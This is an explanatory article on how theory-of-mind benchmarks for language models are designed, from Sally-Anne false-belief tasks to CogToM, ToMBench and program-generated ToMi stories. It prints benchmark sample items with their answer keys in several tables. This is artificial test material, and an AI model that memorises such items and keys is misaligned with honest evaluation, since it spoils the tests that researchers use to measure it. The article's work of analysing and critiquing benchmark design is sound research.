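# How theory-of-mind benchmarks for large language models are built, and why some are much harder than others

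## What a theory-of-mind test asks

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use these to predict or explain what they do. Researchers test large language models for it with benchmarks, which are collections of stories, conversations or games with questions about what someone in them believes, knows, wants or feels. The same model can score above 95% on one benchmark and below 50% on another.

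David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper that asked whether chimpanzees have one. According to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), Premack and Woodruff studied how well the animals anticipated what their caretakers would do. François Quesque, who worked on a proposed common vocabulary for the field, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the term first referred to a naive theory of how the mind works and only later came to mean an ability. He pointed out that one either has a theory or lacks it. Tests can try to grade an ability, though, and most of those now used on language models descend from a handful of experiments with children.

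### The classic false-belief tasks

In a false-belief task, a character believes something the solver knows is wrong, and the solver has to answer according to that belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be mistaken. In their procedure, which psychologists call the unexpected-transfer task, a child watches a protagonist put an object in one place, sees it move to another while the protagonist is away, and then has to say where the protagonist will look for it (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

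The best-known theory-of-mind test dates from 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used two characters named Sally and Anne. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves. Anne moves the ball to her own basket. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the box, because Sally didn't see Anne move the ball. A child who answers "the basket" is reporting where the ball is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

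The other classic design, the unexpected-contents task or Smarties task, uses a container that holds something other than what its outside suggests, so no object has to be moved while someone is away. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) gives the example of a crayon box full of Smarties: someone who has not looked inside will expect crayons. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) includes a version written for language models, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and does not open the bag. To predict what Sam will tell a friend she has found, the solver must ignore the fact that the bag holds popcorn.

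Both designs depend on perceptual access, meaning which events a character could see or hear. They also require skills that have little to do with understanding minds. Early studies suggested that children pass from about the age of four, but sceptics objected that the task also requires language skill and executive functioning, which includes the capacity to hold back an automatic answer. Researchers then built simpler versions that track where infants look, and some reported that 15-month-olds pass. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this work has critics too.

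### What the control questions rule out

One right answer about where Sally will look is weak evidence of theory of mind. There are only two places, so a guesser is right half the time, and several crude rules that have nothing to do with Sally's beliefs give the same answer. Test designers therefore ask other questions alongside the belief question.

A memory question asks where the ball was at the beginning. If a child cannot answer it, a wrong answer about Sally may only mean that the child forgot the start of the story. A reality question asks where the ball is now, which helps identify correct answers given without understanding false belief. For example, a solver that never registered Anne's move will still correctly say that Sally looks in the box. The true-belief control is a matched story in which the character sees the change, so the right answer matches reality.

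The table applies three crude rules to the Sally-Anne story.

| Question | Right answer | Rule: name where the ball is | Rule: name where it started | Rule: assume Sally is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the ball at the start? | box | basket (wrong) | box | box |
| Reality: where is the ball now? | basket | basket | box (wrong) | basket |
| False belief: Sally was away. Where will she look? | box | basket (wrong) | box | box |
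| True-belief control: Sally watched the move. Where will she look? | basket | basket | box (wrong) | box (wrong) |

Only the true-belief control detects a solver that assumes every character is wrong. That solver gets full marks on a test made only of false-belief stories, no matter how many stories or memory and reality questions the test includes.

Kosinski removed the false belief in three ways for each design. In the bag story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is accurate, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag holds. In the transfer stories, the protagonist stays and watches, or hears about the move afterwards, or the object is returned to its original place. He also reversed every story, swapping popcorn with chocolate or the first location with the second, in case a model favoured one of the words.

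### Order of belief

Beliefs can be about other beliefs. "Ann thinks X" is first order, and "Bob thinks that Ann thinks X" is second order. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, trace the second-order test to a 1985 paper by Perner and Wimmer that used a story involving an ice-cream truck.

In the version that van Duijn and colleagues used, Sally and Anne are in a park where the ice-cream truck stands by the fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet. The ice-cream man decides to move to the swings and tells Sally. On the way he meets Anne and tells her too, but Sally doesn't know this. Sally then goes to Anne's house, where Anne's mother says that Anne has left to buy ice cream. The solver must say where Sally thinks Anne went, and the correct answer is the fountain. Both girls have a true belief about where the truck is,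 but Sally has a false belief about what Anne believes. A solver that tracks only what each girl knows about the truck will miss this.

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested nested questions up to the sixth order and found that GPT-4 outperformed adult humans at that level. Weaker models had trouble at much lower orders. In *ToMChallenges*, Ma and colleagues (2023) wrote 30 variations of each classic task and asked six questions about every story, ranging from the facts to what each character thinks the other thinks. On the Sally-Anne stories, GPT-3.5 models struggled with the second-order questions, while GPT-4 answered most of them correctly.

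### Two conditions for a valid test

The controls above address particular wrong ways of reaching a right answer. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the problem more generally. They reviewed psychologists' classic tests and concluded that most do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state. In *FANTOM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) adopted two conditions from that work for testing language models.

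"Non-merging" means that a test must require the solver to keep the character's mental state separate from its own. Suppose you and a friend both think the TV remote is on the sofa, and someone asks where your friend thinks it is. If you say "on the sofa", nobody can tell whether you consulted your friend's belief or your own. A language model has no surroundings of its own to form beliefs about, so Kim and colleagues rely on information asymmetry, where some characters know things that others do not. The model reads the whole conversation while one character misses part of it, and this difference in information stands in for the difference between two people's beliefs.

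Under this condition, a right answer to a true-belief control is not evidence of theory of mind by itself, because the character and the solver agree about everything in the story, as with the remote. The control is useful only alongside a false-belief story that differs from it in one detail.

The other condition, "mentalizing", requires that no simpler process can explain success. Someone who sees a person laughing and reports joy may only have recognised the facial expression. For text, Kim and colleagues worry most about word overlap. If the right answer shares many words with a prominent part of the story, a model can find it by matching words. They wrote wrong answers with high overlap so that a model relying on matching would choose one of them.

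Probably no benchmark can fully meet this condition. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) separate two things people mean when they say a model "has" theory of mind: that it gives the answers people give, and that it computes them the way people do. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, which biologists use to see whether an animal recognises its reflection, without recognising anything. A benchmark score is evidence about a model's answers. To get evidence about how the model computes them, researchers have to rule out alternative explanations one at a time, and there is always another. This seems to be a reason for caution about what a pass means rather than a reason to give up testing, since failures on well-made items are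 still informative.

### How the tests reached language models

Kosinski's study, which first appeared in February 2023, brought the classic tasks to wide attention. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories to avoid items that models had already seen. The final set had 40 tasks, 20 of each classic design. Each task had one false-belief story, three true-belief controls and the reversed versions of all four. After each story, the model had to complete two sentences, one about the facts and one about the protagonist's belief. It got credit for a task only if all 16 completions were right. Guessing between two words for each completion would succeed about once in 65,000 tries.

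The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Kosinski compared this result with a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children and judged the model's performance equal to that of six-year-olds. His scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of children, so the comparison probably doesn't favour the model. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language.

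An older model's results are more useful to anyone building a test. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form. Its score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories at reviewers' request, and then to 20% after he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75% over the same revisions.

Critics doubted that even the stricter version excluded enough. Ullman had already shown that small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent, could make an earlier model fail. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, cited Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal research that scientists should prefer a lower mental faculty to a higher one where either would explain the behaviour. They granted that the rule may lack justification, but they wanted Kosinski's controls extended to rival explanations such as associative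 learning, and the case for theory of mind built up from many kinds of evidence.

The false-belief task also turned out to be a poor guide to other theory-of-mind abilities. In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models on a wider set of tasks. One version of GPT-4 beat humans on false belief, but the best GPT-4 average across all abilities was 75.3%, against 86.1% for humans. They attributed the false-belief result to how often these stories follow one pattern, in which one person moves an object while another is out of the room.

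### Where the classic tasks stand now

Strong models already score near the maximum on this pattern. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tried a more sensitive version in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The test copies a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom on the curse of knowledge, the tendency for people's own knowledge to distort their judgement of what others believe.

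In one test, Alice puts her violin in the blue container, one of four, and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. The model has to give the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container. Alice's belief is the same in every condition, but the model is told different amounts about where the violin is. In one condition, it is told only that the violin is now in another container. In a second, it is told that the violin is in the red container, which now stands where the blue one used to be. In a third, it is told that the violin is in the purple container, which stands somewhere else in the row.

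Yongsatianchot ran 1,350 trials on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, counting each level as a separate model. GPT-5 assigned the blue container a probability close to 100% in every condition and the true location 0%. GPT-4o-mini assigned blue only 12% to 35%, often answering as if the question were where the violin might be. GPT-4o assigned blue 43% when the new location was unknown and about 77% when it was known, the reverse of a curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom's adults did show the bias. Knowing which container held the violin raised their estimate for that container by 11 percentage points, and by a further 15 when the container stood where Alice had left hers.

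GPT-5 therefore gives the logically correct answer but does not behave like a person. Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict what human participants would say. GPT-5 put 80% to 85% on the blue container, while participants had put 59% to 71% there. GPT-5 mentioned research findings in 46% to 62% of its reasoning traces on this question, so it clearly recognised the kind of test it was taking. The study tested only one company's models on one story, but it shows that benchmark builders have to decide early on whether the answer key should record what follows from the story or what people say.

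A perfect score on such questions also does not guarantee that a model playing a character will leave out what the character does not know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who could not hear or could not understand something said nearby. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Eleven open-weight models used speech in a language the character did not know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and inaudible speech at a rate 72 points above. When asked directly, ten of the eleven correctly said in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the language. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol, rarely used the hidden information. For two of the six, changes to the prompt's format and wording raised the rate from almost zero to 13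 and 21 points.

Benchmark builders today are trying to get past saturation, where leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them. They first choose which mental states to test, of which false belief is only one. They then need stories, which can be generated from templates by a program or written by language models or people. Next they word the questions, fix a scoring rule, and check whether a solver could get the answers from patterns in the text or from having seen the items in training. Finally, they have to find out what makes the items hard: how many beliefs and events a solver must track, at which step models go wrong, and whether models cope when they have to act in a game instead of answering questions. Without that information, it is difficult to say why a model does well on one benchmark and badly on the next.

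## Choosing which mental states to test

A benchmark made only of false-belief tasks measures one part of theory of mind. To choose other parts to test, most designers use lists from child psychology.

### The ATOMS inventory

Several recent benchmarks use the same list of abilities, called ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), which Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) published in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*. They searched research databases from 1983 to 2019 and nine test publishers' catalogues for tests suitable for children up to the age of five. They found 220 tests in 830 studies and sorted what the tests measure into seven categories, which they split into 39 narrower abilities.

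Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, wrote test items for all seven categories. The table gives a shortened example of each.

| Category | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Two friends ride a roller coaster. One loves extreme sports and screams. The other shuts her eyes tightly. How does she feel? | Afraid |
| Desire | Ayaka grimaces at a carrot and a cookie but enjoys the broccoli. You prefer cookies. She asks for more food. What do you give her? | Broccoli |
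| Intention | During a bird flu outbreak, a stranger asks a student buying cheap roast chicken whether he has heard the news. What does she mean? | The chicken may not be safe |
| Percept | You and Zhang Qiang stand on opposite sides of a die that has pictures for numbers. You see the sun. What does he see? | The snowflake |
| Knowledge | You write to a pen pal on the equator about building a snowman. Should you explain what snow is? | Yes |
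| Belief | A bag labelled "cabbage" holds a hat. Xiaoming has not looked inside. What does he expect to find? | Cabbage |
| Non-literal communication | A boy takes his dinner without thanking his mother. She says, "You're really polite!" Why? | She is being sarcastic |

The categories overlap. In another item, someone plays a rain stick, an instrument that sounds like rain, near a blind person, who will probably think it is raining. Tong and colleagues classify this item as knowledge, but it could just as well count as false belief. "Knowledge" scores from two benchmarks can therefore measure different things.

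### From one task to 46

Psychologists moved beyond false-belief tests partly because too many people passed them. According to *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, most adults with Asperger's syndrome pass even second-order false-belief tasks, so researchers who expected to find a deficit wrote harder tests. In the strange stories test, a character says something that isn't literally true, and the participant has to explain why. In the faux pas test, the participant has to notice that someone has unintentionally said something hurtful. Designers of language model benchmarks later had the same problem and borrowed many of the same tests.

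*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on five tests: false belief, hinting, irony, faux pas and strange stories. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection but struggled with faux pas, the only test on which LLaMA2 outperformed people.

Follow-up tests changed how both faux pas results should be interpreted. The speaker in a faux pas doesn't know that the remark will hurt, so a model that tends to assume ignorance will do well whether or not it has followed the story. LLaMA2 seems to have had this bias. GPT-4 did poorly because it tended not to commit to a conclusion, even though it could infer what the speaker knew. These models are now old, but true-belief controls address the same problem in the Sally-Anne test, and each paradigm a designer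 adds needs its own controls.

Chen, Wu and colleagues went further with ToMBench, also in 2024. They started from eight psychological tasks, which covered only 19 of the ATOMS abilities they wanted, so they wrote extra items for another 12. They left out the percept category because it requires visual cues. The finished benchmark has 2,860 questions covering 31 abilities.

The wider coverage exposed a weakness that false-belief tasks would have missed. One of the abilities tested is understanding that nobody can imitate something they have never heard of. In a sample item, a robot that knows nothing about plants sways from side to side and bends down. The solver has to choose what it might be imitating from options that include a sunflower in the wind and a robot picking things up, and the robot could know about only the second. People got 93.3% of these items right, while two versions of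 GPT-4 scored 26.7% and 3.3% in English.

GPT-4's average of 75.3% on ToMBench, about ten points below people's, is also out of date. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 79.7% for GPT-4o and 81.8% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that has since been overtaken, in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*.

CogToM has 46 paradigms covering 36 abilities, including percept. Benchmarks can use similar names for different tests. In ToMBench's Unexpected Outcome Test, the solver has to say why someone feels an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, such as guilt after winning a piano competition. In the CogToM task of nearly the same name, two people see a cabbage in a handbag and leave. A third person moves it to a briefcase. One of the first two then returns, finds it and moves it again, and the solver has to say where the other one will look for it. Tong and colleagues chose this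 version deliberately because they read the original psychological literature differently.

### How Tong and colleagues built and ran CogToM

For most paradigms, the team wrote five to ten sets of items by hand. Each set had a scene and one to five multiple-choice questions with four options each. The team turned these sets into a prompt for GPT-5.1, which generated more sets in Chinese with answers, giving 75 to 150 sets per paradigm. Two team members checked the format and the variety of the scenes.

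The team then trained 42 graduate students, and two of them independently answered each question and marked any problems. If a student flagged a question or gave a different answer from GPT-5.1, another reviewer discussed it with them and either revised or dropped it. Finally, the team translated everything into English with Baidu's translation service and checked the results by hand. A total of 49 people worked on supervision and annotation, and 8,513 questions remained.

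GPT-5.1 could not extend two of the paradigms. The Scalar Implicature Task asks what a character would estimate from partial information about a quantity. For this task, the team kept GPT-5.1's stories but rewrote the numbers, which were unusable. GPT-5.1 could not reproduce the structure of the Spatial Construction Task, so the team used a script to put new object names into five handwritten sets.

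The study tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025 and asked every question five times. Four of the runs rotated the options so that the right answer appeared once under each letter, and the fifth used a random order. A model that always chose "A" would get 25% on the four rotated runs. The models had to reply with only a letter, without explanation or reasoning.

### What the scores look like

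The Llama-2 models averaged between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged above 80%. Scores varied more between categories than between models. On emotion, desire and non-literal communication, most results fell between 80% and 95%. On percept, the median was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models differed most on belief and knowledge.

Scores also varied widely within a category. Models averaged about 95% on the Multiple Desires Task, where a character returns to an earlier plan after an interruption, but only about 60% on the Yummy-yucky Task, the broccoli item in the table. In the belief category, accuracy was about 15 points lower on second-order tasks than on first-order tasks. Other benchmarks nest beliefs more deeply.

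Tong and colleagues also compared the paradigms used in earlier benchmarks with those they counted as new, by averaging the accuracy of all 22 models on each question. The averages clustered between 90% and 100% for questions from existing paradigms but were far more spread out for questions from new ones, with a substantial share below 60%, so the new paradigms separate models better.

It is less clear that covering more mental states caused the spread. Two of the paradigms listed as new, the Scalar Implicature Task and the Unexpected Outcome Task, share their names with tasks in ToMBench. Tong and colleagues made the scalar stories more complex and replaced the other task's content, so some of the extra difficulty comes from changing familiar tasks.

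### Do models find hard what children find easy?

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that adult reasoning can be easy for machines and the perceptual skills of a small child hard. Tong and colleagues' broader interpretation is that something similar is true of theory of mind in language models, and they give two kinds of evidence.

One comparison plots the models' average accuracy on each paradigm against how often two human annotators gave the same answer. The two rates were close for most paradigms. In one cluster, however, annotators agreed on more than 90% of questions, while models averaged only 30% to 80% accuracy, and even less on percept.

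Another option is a set of tasks arranged in the order in which children master the abilities they test. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% along this sequence, so it generally did better on the later abilities, roughly the reverse of a child's pattern. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions, which children master late, but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests something they learn early, that people know about what they have perceived.

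No children took CogToM, so the comparison with children is valid only if its written items are about as demanding as the tests that children pass. Several of the items look much more demanding than those tests.

The percept items are the clearest case. To solve the die problem in the table, the solver also needs to know from the scene that opposite faces add up to seven and that faces 1 to 6 show the sun, moon, stars, clouds, umbrellas and snowflakes, in that order. The sun is on face 1, so the opposite face is 6, which shows the snowflakes. The only step that concerns another person is recognizing that Zhang Qiang sees the face opposite yours, and the other steps are looking up symbols and subtracting.

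In the Spatial Construction Task, there is an object at each corner of a table, and the test-taker has to work out how the layout looks from another side. Suppose you see a pencil and a mouse in the near row, with a water bottle and an apple behind them. A person standing to your left sees the bottle and the pencil in the near row, with the apple and the mouse behind. Many adults would want to draw the table to work this out. ATOMS separates complex perspective taking, which requires mental rotation, from the simple kind. A language model also has to build the layout from a paragraph of text, whereas a child in a laboratory can look at the objects. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that turning visual tests into text makes them less faithful to the originals.

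The ban on written reasoning probably hurts most on items like these, which have several steps. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It gave 2,154 of the English CogToM questions to 12 models. GPT-5.6 Luna ran at a low reasoning setting, while the others had little or no room to reason. On a group of 505 questions that includes the percept items, Luna scored 75.2%, eight points above the next-best model. It did not lead outright in any other group. Luna differs from the other models in more than its reasoning, so its lead may have other causes. Running the same model on the percept items with reasoning switched on and off would be a more direct test.

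Gong and colleagues compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning model scored higher in every pairing on ToMBench, by between 0.6 and 5.5 points, but lower in every pairing on ToMATO, a benchmark built from conversations between role-playing models. The ban therefore plausibly explains much of the percept result, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

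Other percept questions are much easier for models. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its stories on a picture-book test from developmental psychology. In one item, leaves hide the largest of three apples from Grandpa, so when a child asks for the big apple, he picks the medium one. GPT-4o, which Tong and colleagues also tested, got 85.7% of the percept stories right from text alone, compared with 87.5% for people. GPT-5.4 got them all right. The set is small, apparently 21 stories, and models received feedback between questions. Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with a general inability to work out what others see.

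The See-Know result is better evidence for the authors' view. In the sample item, Kazuha shows a picture of a maple tree and says that treasure lies under it. Ayaka and Shogun are watching, but Yoimiya is asleep in the same room. Shogun leaves, Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha names a second tree. The solver must say who would dig under each tree. This needs more state tracking than the basic insight does, but a model would also get it wrong if it assumed that everyone in the room knows what Kazuha said.

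Language models do seem prone to using that rule. In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own rules for answering theory-of-mind questions and keep those that raised its score. They then translated the rules into code and ran them on thousands of small stories with known answers. Of the 330 rules they could classify as right or wrong, 86.7% gave a wrong answer in at least one story where they were supposed to apply. One such rule was that people in a room know what happens there, which fails when somebody is asleep. Counting how often GPT-5.1 chose each wrong option could settle whether it made this mistake or lost track of who had left.

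The Yummy-yucky Task supports Tong and colleagues most directly because it involves no arithmetic and very little tracking. It adapts a 1997 experiment with 14- and 18-month-olds. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5% and Llama-2-7B less than 20%, both below chance, which suggests that they chose the food that "you" like. But both models date from 2023, and the dip that Tong and colleagues point to among the leading models is on See-Know.

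The comparison with human agreement also has problems. The annotators were graduate students whose training included worked examples of the tasks, while the models saw no examples. The agreement figures come from draft items, some of which the team later revised or dropped, while the model scores come from the finished test. For percept, Tong and colleagues report 100% agreement in their discussion, but their table gives 93.6% for the die task. The Spatial Construction Task had no double annotation.

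In other places, the answer key is open to doubt. The rain stick item belongs to a paradigm on which models averaged about 50%, and Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to represent what others perceive. The two annotators agreed on only 70.6% of those drafts, and reviewers found defects in 27.6% of them. In one item that was kept, a man with his eyes covered smells shredded ginger fried with sugar. According to the key, he will think it is ginger cola, because that is more common. "Stir fried ginger shreds with sugar" is also an option, and a reader who has never heard of ginger cola might well choose it.

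GPT-5.1 helped write the items, but this is a smaller problem for the argument. The team revised or removed many items when people rejected GPT-5.1's answer, so the remaining questions probably favor it slightly. That makes its rank against other models less reliable, but it cannot explain a score as low as 62%.

The data support a narrower claim than Tong and colleagues make. Models that must answer at once do badly when a text asks them to rotate a layout or work out the far side of a die, and even GPT-5.1 had trouble tracking who knew what in a crowded scene. Showing that models lack abilities that toddlers have would require testing both on comparable items.

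### What wider coverage gains and costs

Testing a wider range of mental states keeps a designer from drawing conclusions about theory of mind from one familiar story pattern. It also reveals unexpected failures, as with the robot that had never seen a plant, and can show differences between models that all score near 100% on older tasks.

Each new mental state also requires other skills, though. Percept items need spatial reasoning, scalar items need arithmetic, and hints and jokes need cultural knowledge. A designer can test these skills separately with control questions. For the die, the control question would be which picture is on the face opposite the sun, with nobody else in the scene. If a model fails this question, its answer to the original item isn't evidence about whether it can take another person's view.

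Covering more abilities also leaves fewer questions for each one. Some abilities in ToMBench have only 20. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its score on 20 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 18 points either way. Generating more questions helps only if they really differ. The 300 Spatial Construction questions come from five sets with the nouns swapped, so a model with a faulty method of rotating a layout will repeat its mistake across all of them.

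A single average then hides most of what the designer set out to measure. The table shows results for two of the models that Chung and colleagues ran on CogToM. The model Jev chooses among supplied options and returns probabilities instead of writing text.

| Group of questions | Number | Jev-1.13 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 212 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Belief | 440 | 76.6% | 70.7% |
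| Goals, desires and intentions | 469 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Emotion | 331 | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Social and non-literal meaning | 197 | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Unassigned, including percept | 505 | 67.1% | 75.2% |
| All questions | 2,154 | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Jev and Luna have almost identical averages, but Jev scores six points higher on belief and Luna scores eight points higher on the group that includes percept. Their order depends on the weighting, with Luna ahead by 0.2 points if every question counts equally and Jev ahead by about 0.4 if every group does. The number of questions in each group often reflects how easy they were to produce, so a designer who publishes an overall score should also publish the scores by category and explain the weights.

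## Generating stories by program

CogToM's reviewers had to decide the correct answer to each question individually. Designers can avoid most of that work by having a program write the stories. The program records who saw each event, so it can compute the right answer to any question about the story.

A program can also produce equal numbers of each type of story, or pairs of stories that differ in one detail. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses such pairs to study how a model internally tracks beliefs. In its stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill an opaque container, and the text states whether one can see what the other does.

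A program covers only the situations its designer has coded, so most generated benchmarks are about where things are and who knows it.

### How a program keeps track of beliefs

The program starts with a record of the world, meaning where every person and object is. It keeps a similar record of what each character believes, and another of what each character thinks each of the others believes. For every new event, it goes through these steps:

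1. Check that the event is possible. For example, nobody can enter a room they are already in.
2. Update the record of the world.
3. List the witnesses, meaning everyone in the room where the event happens.
4. Update the beliefs of each witness and leave everyone else's alone.
5. Update what one character thinks another believes only if both are witnesses.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to any order of belief. For example, the program updates what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl believes only if all three saw the event. However, n characters with beliefs nested m deep require up to n^m records, so five characters and fourth-order beliefs need up to 625.

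The rule assumes that everyone in a room notices who else is there, and that people who are away believe nothing has changed.

### A worked example

The story below is a five-line example from *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018), with one line added for Sally's return. The containers are closed, so characters have to look inside to see what they hold. The last five columns show where the milk is and where the characters think it is.

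| Event | In the kitchen | Reality | Anne believes | Sally believes | Anne thinks Sally believes | Sally thinks Anne believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anne enters the kitchen. | Anne | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Sally enters the kitchen. | Anne, Sally | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3. The milk is in the fridge. | Anne, Sally | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 4. Sally leaves the kitchen. | Anne | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
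| 5. Anne moves the milk to the pantry. | Anne | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 6. Sally enters the kitchen. | Anne, Sally | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge | fridge |

Only Anne sees the fifth event, so the program updates its records of the world and of Anne's own belief. It leaves the other three records unchanged because each involves Sally.

The program can now read off the answers from the last row:

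- Reality: where is the milk? In the pantry.
- First order: where will Sally look for it? In the fridge.
- Second order: where does Sally think Anne will look? In the fridge. Anne would really look in the pantry, so Sally is wrong about Anne's belief as well as about the milk.

These answers are correct only if the containers are closed. Nematzadeh and colleagues instead assumed that anyone who enters a room sees where everything in it is. Under their convention, Sally sees the milk when she comes back, Anne sees her come in, and every entry in the last row becomes "pantry". The same six sentences therefore have two answer keys, and if the designer doesn't tell the solver which convention applies, the test partly measures whether the solver guesses it.

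### From bAbI to ToMi

Nematzadeh and colleagues modelled their stories on bAbI, a set of toy reading tasks from Facebook that neural networks had almost solved by then. They wrote a grammar that lists the people, the objects and what each may do, and a program used it to generate true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. In a second-order false-belief story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk out of the fridge and goes out, and Sally comes back and sees where the milk is now. Anne then wrongly thinks that Sally still believes it is in the fridge.

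Each story came with four questions. The right answer was always either the first place the milk had been or the second.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | first | first | first |
| Where is the milk really? | second | second | second |
| Where will Sally look for it? | second | first | second |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | second | first | first |

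The table shows how to answer the questions without reasoning about beliefs. The memory and reality questions have the same answer in every story. The second-order question only requires checking whether Sally ever leaves, and the first-order question only requires identifying the false-belief story. In the published examples, that story has five lines and the other two have four and seven, so a solver could identify it by counting lines.

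One of the networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues trained on these stories often failed the first-order question but usually got the second-order question right, the reverse of what people do. They suspected that it could learn a single answer for both types of false-belief story but not a different answer for each. When they gave both types the same first-order answer, which made the key wrong, the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. So its accuracy depended more on whether the two types shared an answer than on how deeply the beliefs were nested.

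The best version of each of the four networks scored 100% when a story contained one episode, and between 82% and 94% when it contained several. Adding irrelevant sentences at random, with a 10% chance before each line, cut the best score from 94% to 77%.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) replaced the fixed scripts with a more random generator. The resulting benchmark, ToMi, became the standard one of this kind. The program shuffles the order in which characters arrive and lets Sally leave before or after the move. She may come back or appear in a different room, and Anne may leave too. A third character can enter and leave, and up to two irrelevant remarks, such as that someone hates the pantry, can appear anywhere in the story.

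In ToMi, a character leaving therefore no longer means that someone has a false belief. Randomly generated stories are not evenly split among the three types, so the program uses its record of the characters' beliefs to classify each story, then discards the surplus until it has equal numbers of each type.

### What ToMi left predictable

ToMi still has only six kinds of sentence, each with fixed wording, and they can occur in only a limited number of orders. Sclar and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it scored 98.5% on the benchmark. They then wrote three new story structures with the same kinds of sentence. The model scored 51% on two false-belief stories joined together, 68% on stories with three active characters, and 32% on stories where an object moved between four containers. It had learned ToMi's story structures, whether or not it had also memorised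 individual stories.

The answer key was also sometimes doubtful. In one template, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in the basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. According to the key, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. In a small test with 20 people, 80% agreed with the key when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20% agreed when it was an apple moved to a pantry.

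The people had a good reason to disagree with the answer key. Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so Ethan would probably see Oliver put the apple there. In ToMi, the pantry is in the front yard because characters never change rooms unless the story mentions it. A computed answer is right only under the program's assumptions, which readers may not share. Sclar and colleagues added a sentence giving each container's location after it first appears, and corrected wrong answers to some second-order questions.

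To vary the wording too, they made ParaphrasedToMi. They used GPT-3 to generate other ways to write each kind of sentence, then removed the bad ones by hand. This left 21 ways to say that someone enters a room, 19 to say that someone leaves one and 38 to say where an object is. On ParaphrasedToMi, the model they had trained on ToMi scored 40 points lower on false-belief questions but about the same on the others. A network that other researchers had designed for such stories scored 54 points lower on average.

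Some of that loss may come from the paraphrases. Those for entering a room include "approached" and "came by". If Sally only approaches the kitchen, she doesn't witness what happens inside, but the program still counts her as a witness. Rewording a story after it has been generated always carries this risk, because the program computes the answers from the original events and the solver reads the new text.

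### Logic puzzles about knowledge

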